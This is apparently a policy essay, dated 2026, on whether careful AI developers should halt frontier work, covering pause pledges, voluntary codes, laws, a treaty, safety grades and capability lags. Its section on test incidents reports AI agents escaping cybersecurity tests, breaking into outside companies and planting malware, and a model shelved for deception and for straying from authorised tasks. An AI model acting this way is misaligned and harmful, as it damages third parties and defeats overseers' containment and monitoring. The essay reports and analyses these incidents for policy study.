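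A and B could leave C out of the condition and stop as a pair, but C could then take the lead, and a developer that refused to sign is probably not the most careful of the three. Including C, however, gives it a veto over the pause. This dilemma is less serious the further behind C is. If C is a year behind, A and B can stop for nine months without it and still be ahead, so a sensible condition names only the developers that could catch up during the pause.

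If C is level with them, somebody has to change C's incentives. Suppose continuing to race is worth *G* to C, and C expects a penalty *F* with probability *p* for doing so. It will sign when *pF* is greater than *G*. For a company that thinks it might own the most valuable product in history, *G* is enormous. A fine probably won't be enough, but losing its chips or its customers might be.

Employees could use the same device. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge to spend at least *K* months away from work on making models more capable, if at least *N* employees at each frontier lab sign. A public website would show the number of signers at each lab without naming the labs. Any lab with fewer than *N* signers would block the walkout at every lab. A lower *N* would make that less likely, but fewer people would have to walk out.

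### What the heads of developers have said

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing. He replied, "I think so," but added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards. The journalist Robert Wright, excerpted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), called his answer pretty easy to give, since nobody expects all the others to agree any time soon.

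PauseAI (2026) took Hassabis's answer as support in principle, and its marchers in London asked the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to match it. But he was answering an interviewer, and his answer didn't commit Google to anything. In July he made a more definite proposal. According to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, he wanted an American standards body to see new models 30 days before launch, and the frontier labs to coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. By September he had become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and someone else ran the lab, so he could no longer make a promise as its head.

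Amodei was more doubtful at Davos, where he said that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement to slow down together would be very hard to get, according to Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*. Less than five months later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. By November Amodei was outlining a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit both the overall pace of development and the speed at which AI could improve itself. None of this is a promise to halt development, and Altman has also said clearly that pacing doesn't mean stopping, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech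 industry* (2026).

Mark Zuckerberg has acted as C. Four days after Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all endorsed slower development, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (ABC News, 2026) reported his view that each company should ensure the safety of its own technology. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that he expects competition to push companies into making their models safe. This fits Karnofsky's prediction about him. But Meta is behind the frontier, so the leaders could agree on a short pause without it.

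Some listeners thought the four were bluffing. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. His dare doesn't account for the problem of stopping alone. It is fairer if he meant only that the two leaders could slow down by as much as their lead allows. OpenAI's lobbying is better evidence of bad faith. The New York legislator Alex Bores, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states.

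### Who joins a voluntary code

In October 1989, the American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a code of ten principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. The industry was trying to repair its reputation, which had collapsed in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. But the code had no penalties, and the association expelled no one for falling short. Members chose their own targets and graded their own progress, with no outside checks.

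King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested the programme using the toxic emissions reports that American factories had to file from 1987 to 1996. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated what a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit. A facility that emitted more counted as dirty for its kind, and a firm's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by size.

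Members were more likely to be large, well-known, dirtier than other firms and in dirtier branches of the industry. They then cleaned up no faster than non-members, and in some analyses more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the safer conclusion is only that the programme did not make its members clean up faster. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, perhaps because critics had turned their attention to them.

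People who object to an AI norm expect the reverse, that careful developers would comply and careless ones would stay out. The difference probably depends on how much a firm must give up to comply. Responsible Care was easy to join and gave firms some protection if something went wrong, which is most valuable to a firm with something to hide. A norm against frontier AI development would require a company to give up its main business, so only strong scruples or strong pressure would make it comply. The AI safety pledges that let companies keep building are more like Responsible Care, so a signature on one is not a sign that a company is careful.

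The study has limits. Firms had to adopt the code to stay in their trade association, so participation reflected membership in the association as much as support for the code, and King and Lenox found no rush of dirty firms to join later. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than non-members. King and Lenox contrasted the programme with a similar body in the nuclear power industry, which by one detailed account greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The US regulator backed the nuclear industry's own inspectors, and once ordered a shutdown after they shared their findings. By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its codes and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

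Two voluntary AI agreements have drawn different groups of signers. The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. No large Chinese developer signed that summer. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among ten companies that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which commits signers to outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines. Neither Google nor Meta signed, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

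Meta joined neither, and Anthropic, which has the best safety grade, joined both. This looks partly like the sorting that the objection predicts, but Mistral signed the European code although its leaders play down the danger, and xAI, which got an F, signed part of it. They had a practical reason to sign, since the code gives signers a simple way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act binds them whether they sign or not, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. No law backs the Paris Call, and Google, which had signed the European code, didn't join it. Two cases can't prove much, but they fit King and Lenox's conclusion that a code needs somebody outside the industry who can punish violations.

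### Laws that don't ask who is willing

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Its fines rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, and from 2028 it will also require large frontier developers to pass an independent audit every year, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

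These laws apply to developers above a certain size, whether or not they agree to be bound. Meta could refuse the European code and ignore the Paris Call, but it can't opt out of SB 53. The penalties are tiny, however. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the threshold, and a far smaller share of Meta's. The three laws are good evidence that a law can bind unwilling developers, but since none of them orders anyone to stop training, they provide very little evidence that a law can halt development.

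The US government came closer to halting one in June 2026. On the 12th, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, even though a presidential order that month had said it created no licensing requirement.

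An order from one government department made two frontier models unavailable to users for 19 days, whereas the 2023 pause letter had stopped nobody. But the order applied only to Anthropic, the most careful developer by the AI Safety Index's grades, and didn't stop it from training other models. A government that restricts one developer at a time can let the others take the lead, just as a norm can, so a rule has to be binding and apply to every developer.

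### A treaty, in detail

Scher and colleagues describe a possible general rule. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, because neither trusts the other and each would want to check compliance itself. New training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, a limit one-hundredth of the threshold at which SB 53 begins to apply. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so training an equivalent model the same way would be illegal, but people could keep using existing models.

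To enforce this, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s would need to run continuously for about two years to reach the legal limit, which would give inspectors some time to find a hidden project.

The most controversial part is a ban on research into more capable general models. Scher and colleagues dislike it but think the rest would fail without it. Better methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a run that needs 10^24 operations today would need less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could do it without asking permission. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills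 for this research, few enough to monitor through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

In November 2025 they thought the plan would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but they admitted that the political will did not exist. They also warned that once AI could do much of AI research, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is close to this point, if not already past it.

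Amodei has suggested agreements that would demand less than a halt. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists them from easiest to hardest: a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing before release; and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. A cap is easier to sign than a halt because nobody has to stop developing AI. For the same reason, it would not satisfy people who think the end result would be fatal.

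### Flight, holdouts and hidden projects

The objection that firms might move to escape a binding rule is weaker when the rule applies wherever a product is offered. The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever its headquarters are. A company can still withhold its product, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its Llama models. That protects Europeans from the product, but if the danger lies in building the system, a rule about sales doesn't address it. A rule on building has to apply to data centres, which are much harder to move than a head office.

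States that stay out are a bigger problem. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei, quoted by Berkowitz, takes the milder view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Scher and colleagues also think national rules would not be enough. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months, and that an unenforced agreement between the United States and China would gain perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up. The coalition they propose would therefore deny chips to outsiders, then impose sanctions, and finally disrupt a dangerous project by other means. This deals with selective compliance among states only if the two most powerful states are careful themselves, and neither is yet.

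Rules can also miss developers that nobody sees. The start-up Safe Superintelligence planned to build superintelligence before selling any products, and a company with no sales can't cross a threshold of $500 million in revenue. Secret government projects are even harder to find. Scher and colleagues list them among the main threats to their treaty, and concede that leaders who suspected one might be tempted to abandon the agreement and race.

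Established companies may gain from rules that burden newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to pace it. That is a good reason not to let the leading companies write the rules, but it doesn't justify leaving them unregulated, since the state laws burden them most.

### Why the norm might have to come first

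People who want a norm can accept most of this and still answer that laws need public support, and that treating frontier development as disgraceful helps to create it. Events in September 2026 are some evidence for this. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the 8th, and by the 13th members of Congress were urging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and four of the most powerful people in the industry had endorsed slower development. The resignation can't explain all of this, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and midterm elections were near. But it was the kind of departure that the objection counts as a loss, and it came just before the strongest demand for binding rules so far.

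A law would also need the norm after it passed. The MIRI treaty relies on whistleblowers, and a researcher is more likely to report a secret project that colleagues would find shameful than one they would admire.

The norm could also make it disgraceful to refuse to sign a conditional promise, rather than to build. A careful developer could then comply without giving up its place, and the disapproval would fall on whoever refused. Zuckerberg has shown no sign that this would trouble him, but it might trouble the people he depends on, since his own chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Zuckerberg complained the same day that the rival labs' talk was full of doom.

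## How much safer it is to have careful developers in front

The objection to the norm depends heavily on how much less likely a catastrophe is with a careful developer in the lead. Nobody has measured this difference. The evidence consists of expert grades, tests of models, and what companies did when something went wrong.

### What the grades measure

The Future of Life Institute published the newest edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent a questionnaire to the nine companies being graded, five of which answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and could weigh the indicators within an area as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score,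 in which an A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0.

| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
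| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic's score is eight times Mistral's. The scores rank companies' practices, and nobody knows how much risk a point on this scale removes, so the ratio doesn't mean that Mistral is eight times as dangerous.

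Anthropic and OpenAI have the same letter grades for risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities, and for existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping control of systems as capable as people. More than half of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, by letter grade, comes from governance and information sharing. If Anthropic alone stopped, the new leader would probably be a company that these experts consider about equally prepared for a catastrophe. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all stopped, the new leaders would be companies with an F in existential safety.

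Even then, the difference might be between an inadequate plan and no plan. Reviewers found that the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored higher mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another complained that companies advertise their products as safer than the alternatives when they differ only marginally on the largest risks. If this reviewer is right, the objection to the norm is weak, but the other six reviewers may not share this opinion.

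The grades also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The institute had to assume that official reports were true, and it could not assess how well companies protect their models from theft. A secretive company with excellent security would do badly. The institute admits that it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed the institute's Statement on Superintelligence. These reward companies for cooperating with the institute, which is a campaign group, though they can't change the overall scores much.

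Tests of the models themselves depend less on what companies publish. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the measured risk of OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low over a year, while the risk of losing control of xAI's Grok models rose sharply. DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models at first became riskier in areas such as biology and hacking, then improved. In December, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how models behave when they work as agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst.

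Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is one of these open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* puts it only a few months behind leading American models in ability but far behind in safety. Z.ai's chief executive signed the Statement on Superintelligence, so a signature is not a good guide to how safe a company's models are.

These results suggest that the leaders' safety advantage goes beyond written policies, at least for misuse. They are less informative about loss of control, because a company whose model refuses to help a criminal today may not know how to control a much more capable model.

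### When the models broke into real systems

The institute stopped collecting evidence seven weeks before a series of incidents came to light. Between July and September 2026, it emerged that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Developers run these tests to learn how well a model can hack, so they switch off some of the usual safeguards and tell the model to attack a practice target. The models were not supposed to have access to the open internet.

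OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. At Anthropic and Meta, the cause was a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The testing firm Irregular was involved at both companies and also at Google, according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026). Three developers with grades from C+ to D+ therefore had much the same accident with the same contractor, and whatever Anthropic does better than Meta didn't prevent it.

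#### Detection

OpenAI had several warnings. According to its technical report, in late May an internal team saw AI agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to similar activity, and OpenAI reports that the people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI took the affected system offline, made some repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. A day later agents began getting out again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI noticed the intrusion on 19 July, after Hugging Face had already stopped it.

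Anthropic took much longer to notice. It began looking on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. Within a day it had found three cases among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two victims it reached had not noticed either. The search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR. The developer with the best safety grade had therefore overlooked a break-in by its own model for about seven months.

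Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, criticized Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta before Google's case was known, saying she was surprised that they had not been watching such tests as they happened (Osmonbekov 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*).

#### Disclosure and response

The companies differed more in what they told the public. Anthropic announced its first three cases a week after it started looking, though no journalist or victim had exposed them. OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement the day after it linked them to the attack. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

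Meta confirmed its case in August, after the news site The Information reported it. It promised a full retrospective, but Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called its first statement very brief and vague. Google's models broke into three companies in May, but the public only learned of it in September, from the Wall Street Journal. TechSpot criticised Google's silence in the headline *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026). Until the Journal's report, Google had been one of the only AI labs without a known security lapse, according to Sabin (2026) in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

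A company that never reviews its test records won't find any incidents to disclose, so the absence of xAI and DeepSeek from the list of known incidents doesn't show that their models behaved well.

Anthropic and OpenAI also investigated in more depth. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of trouble. It first described the cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its prompts had told the models they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September. Its closer analysis found that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their task recklessly. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. When Anthropic recreated a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time,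 while two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for further cases and gave METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, to investigate independently with access to Anthropic's records and staff. OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike and the research groups METR and Redwood Research. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that it could have responded earlier and listed the warnings its staff had missed.

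On this evidence, careful developers are clearly better at admitting and studying failures, but there is little sign that they are better at preventing them. Openness can still reduce the chance of a catastrophe. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find its own break-ins, and Anthropic added new tests and monitoring based on what it learned. But developers can learn this way only from failures that people survive, and a company that takes months to notice an escape might not get a second chance with a much more capable system.

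A US senator concluded that voluntary care wasn't enough. In a letter about Meta's case, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties before something worse happened.

### Decisions that cost something

A company's willingness to give up a product is better evidence of care than its published policies. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

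These faults could contribute to a loss of control, so the decision concerned a substantive safety issue. OpenAI made it during a close race with Anthropic. A developer without such tests, or without a rule for acting on them, would probably have released the model. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions.

The sacrifice was fairly small, however. OpenAI held back one model but did not stop development, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was about as capable as Anthropic's best public model. Anthropic's six-week training delay was similar in scale. Both cases suggest that careful developers will accept weeks of delay, but they leave open whether those developers would accept a year if safety required it.

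Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outsiders check more of their work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access much like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

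This access addresses one of the Index's main weaknesses, which is that its graders had to take companies at their word. METR's evidence on how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating came from a similar arrangement. But evaluators can only report a danger, and the company still decides whether to stop.

In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, a careless developer was twice as likely as a careful one to cause a catastrophe. That ratio might be reasonable for the difference between the three leaders and the companies with failing grades. It looks much too large for the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the same grade for existential safety, have both had models break into other companies' systems, and have both accepted short delays. The objection is therefore much stronger against a norm that removes all the leaders than against one that persuades a single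 company to leave.

### Whether careful developers improve the others

Careful companies could matter even if their own models are only slightly safer, provided that others copy their methods.

Anthropic claims that its safety framework, published in September 2023, influenced other developers. In its February 2026 review of the policy, it wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI's appeared in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's in May 2024. The order fits Anthropic's account, but the later frameworks may have had other causes. METR was urging every developer to adopt such a policy in 2023, and governments were asking for them too. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before an AI summit in Seoul, where companies promised to produce one. Anthropic probably gave the others a model to follow, though they might have written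 something similar without it.

By mid-2026, five of the nine companies in the Index had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had not. The practice has spread least among the companies that most need to improve. A framework can also do little to constrain a company. Reviewers judged xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because nobody at the company had clear authority to act on them.

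The best example of influence is more recent. In September, Amodei proposed letting evaluators work inside AI companies. OpenAI took up the proposal and had signed its first agreements about two months later. The practice may soon reach less willing developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It is unclear whether Amodei's proposal would have worked so quickly without that summer's break-ins, which had made all the companies look careless.

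#### Filters for biological weapons

Anthropic also says that some companies, which it doesn't name, have copied its defences against people who want help with biological weapons. These defences use classifiers, separate programs that check what a user asks and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. Anthropic had to build increasingly accurate classifiers to meet its own policy. If competitors use them too, that is a practical benefit beyond published documents.

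A company can run classifiers on a model that people use through its servers, but it can't make people keep them on a model they have downloaded and run themselves. This limits how much good a careful leader can do, because somebody who wants to build a weapon will choose whichever capable model has the fewest safeguards. If an open-weight model reaches a dangerous level of ability a few months after the leaders' models, the leaders' classifiers will have provided a few months of protection. That time can be used to prepare other defences, such as vaccines and screening of DNA orders, but the eventual risk still depends on the careless developers who follow.

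#### Influence on the law

Careful developers influence careless ones most reliably through legislation. Anthropic says that the principles behind voluntary frameworks helped to shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code of practice. This is plausible, since all three call for developers to publish the kind of document that Anthropic pioneered. Lawmakers can more easily require a practice that several companies already follow, because the other companies can't easily call it impossible.

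But these laws would not disappear if Anthropic left the frontier. It was good to have a careful company there to influence them, but that supports staying only if the company will do as much for future laws. Congress is already considering stronger rules than those in the voluntary frameworks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

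#### Influence in the other direction

Careless developers can also make careful ones less careful. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

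These conditions make the clause narrower than critics sometimes suggest, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the framework they examined in June 2026 still left room for such adjustments. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic probably deserves some blame for the weakening of frameworks in 2026 if it deserves credit for their spread in 2023.

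The clause also weakens the argument for keeping OpenAI in front. That argument depends on OpenAI staying careful when a reckless rival catches up, but OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its requirements in that situation.

### A race in the laboratory

Most of the evidence on how competition affects care comes from theory or from the companies' own explanations. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this effect on 338 people they recruited online and paired as rival companies.

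In each round, both players chose between two kinds of development. Safe moved them forward one step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, which the players split if they were tied. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The risk was proportional to how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

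Under these rules, a player gains by being slightly less safe than a safe rival. Take a race of nine rounds, the average length, with a maximum risk of 90%. If both players always choose Safe, they tie and get 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins with only a 10% risk of a setback and can expect about 99 units. Choosing Unsafe in every round would lower that to about 12. But if both players choose Unsafe once, each has to choose it again to get ahead, and this can keep repeating.

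Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60% (they added the 10% group later), and that people with a greater taste for risk would choose it more often. Neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds that they would now choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. This would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

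The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they trailed by. This association was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113).

Companies may behave differently from the players in this experiment. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas a reckless AI developer endangers everyone else. They also had no regulators, employees or reputations to worry about. Every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment can't show how people would behave without a rival. The main patterns also need to be tested again on new players, because they emerged only after the original predictions had failed.

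If companies do copy one another in this way, a careful company at the frontier could encourage others to be careful, as Amodei hopes, but a careless one could encourage them to be careless. The results give less support to the hope that careless developers would relax once their careful rivals had gone. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a rival who chose Safe, those with a bigger lead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

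## How quickly others would fill the gap

If careful developers stopped, careless ones would first have to catch up to where the leaders stopped, and then make further progress without anyone to follow. Researchers regularly measure how far behind the followers are, but nobody has measured how fast the followers would advance on their own, because the leaders have never stopped.

### The measured lags

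Leads at the top are short. GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, but Epoch AI found that the 17 models that led between February 2024 and June 2026 held it for a median of about seven weeks. Some of them replaced a model from the same company, so the median doesn't measure exactly how long a rival takes to catch up. Globaia, which charts the same data, counts 12 changes of leading developer since GPT-4, or about one every four months. In November, OpenAI matched Claude Fable 5.2 about a week after that model's release.

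American companies with poor safety grades are close behind Anthropic and OpenAI. By Epoch AI's scores, Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was about level with models that the two companies had released two months earlier. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), xAI's Grok 4.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then 11 weeks old, on a set of coding tests.

Downloadable models are further back. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best downloadable model and looked for the last date on which no existing model was clearly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the downloadable model must score higher rather than be too close to call. The average difference in score was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for the frontier. Even this may be too short, because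 downloadable models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions are secret. According to *How far behind are open models?*, they trail by 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones.

The gap between the United States and China is harder to pin down. In April CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 came within three points of the top of Artificial Analysis' index. On 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

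A week later, the British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which suggested that the headline was premature. They asked models to turn 41 known flaws in web browser software into working attacks. K3 never gained full control of its target, while the strongest models did in 20 cases on average. In a simulated break-in at a company, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the best American models completed 28.5.

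| Comparison | Lag | Source and period |
|---|---|---|
| Each leading model and the one that replaced it | About 7 weeks (median) | Epoch AI, February 2024 to June 2026 |
| Best closed and best downloadable model | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI, January to May 2026 |
| Best closed and best downloadable model, hacking only | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Best American and best Chinese model | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI, 2023 to about the end of 2025 |
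| Best American model and DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI, April 2026 |

### Going on without a leader

All these figures measure how long ago the leaders reached a follower's current level. Followers can build on the leaders' work, so even a short lag doesn't show how fast they could advance without it.

A simple formula separates the two things. Suppose the leaders would need *T* more months to build a dangerously powerful system, and the best remaining follower is *L* months behind. The follower can probably reach the leaders' stopping point at its usual speed, because their papers and existing models will still be around. After that, suppose it takes *k* times as long as the leaders would have taken to make the same progress. It gets to the dangerous system after *L* + *kT* months instead of *T*, so the delay is

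*L* + (*k* − 1)*T*.

If the follower is just as fast on its own, *k* is 1 and the delay equals the measured lag. If *L* is 3 months, *T* is 12 months and *k* is 1.5, the delay is nine months, most of it from the follower's slower pace. The delay therefore depends heavily on *k*, which in turn depends on what followers now get from leaders.

Followers get ideas from the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google developed the modern language model, the scaling laws and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Leaders also borrow ideas from followers. DeepSeek, for example, invented training methods that others now use. But running experiments takes a lot of computing power, so Epoch AI doubts that poorer companies will out-invent richer ones. The leaders also publish less than they used to, so followers have already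 lost some of this help.

Just knowing that something can be done also helps other developers. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several developers built their own within months, some with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. A developer with nobody ahead of it would have to explore the dead ends as well.

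Investors need the same kind of reassurance. OpenAI's early success persuaded companies to spend sums they had previously refused to. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*). Investors would remember that figure if Anthropic left, so they would have little doubt about the size of the market. But its exit might make them hesitate to fund the next, much larger data centre, because nobody would yet have shown that it was worth building.

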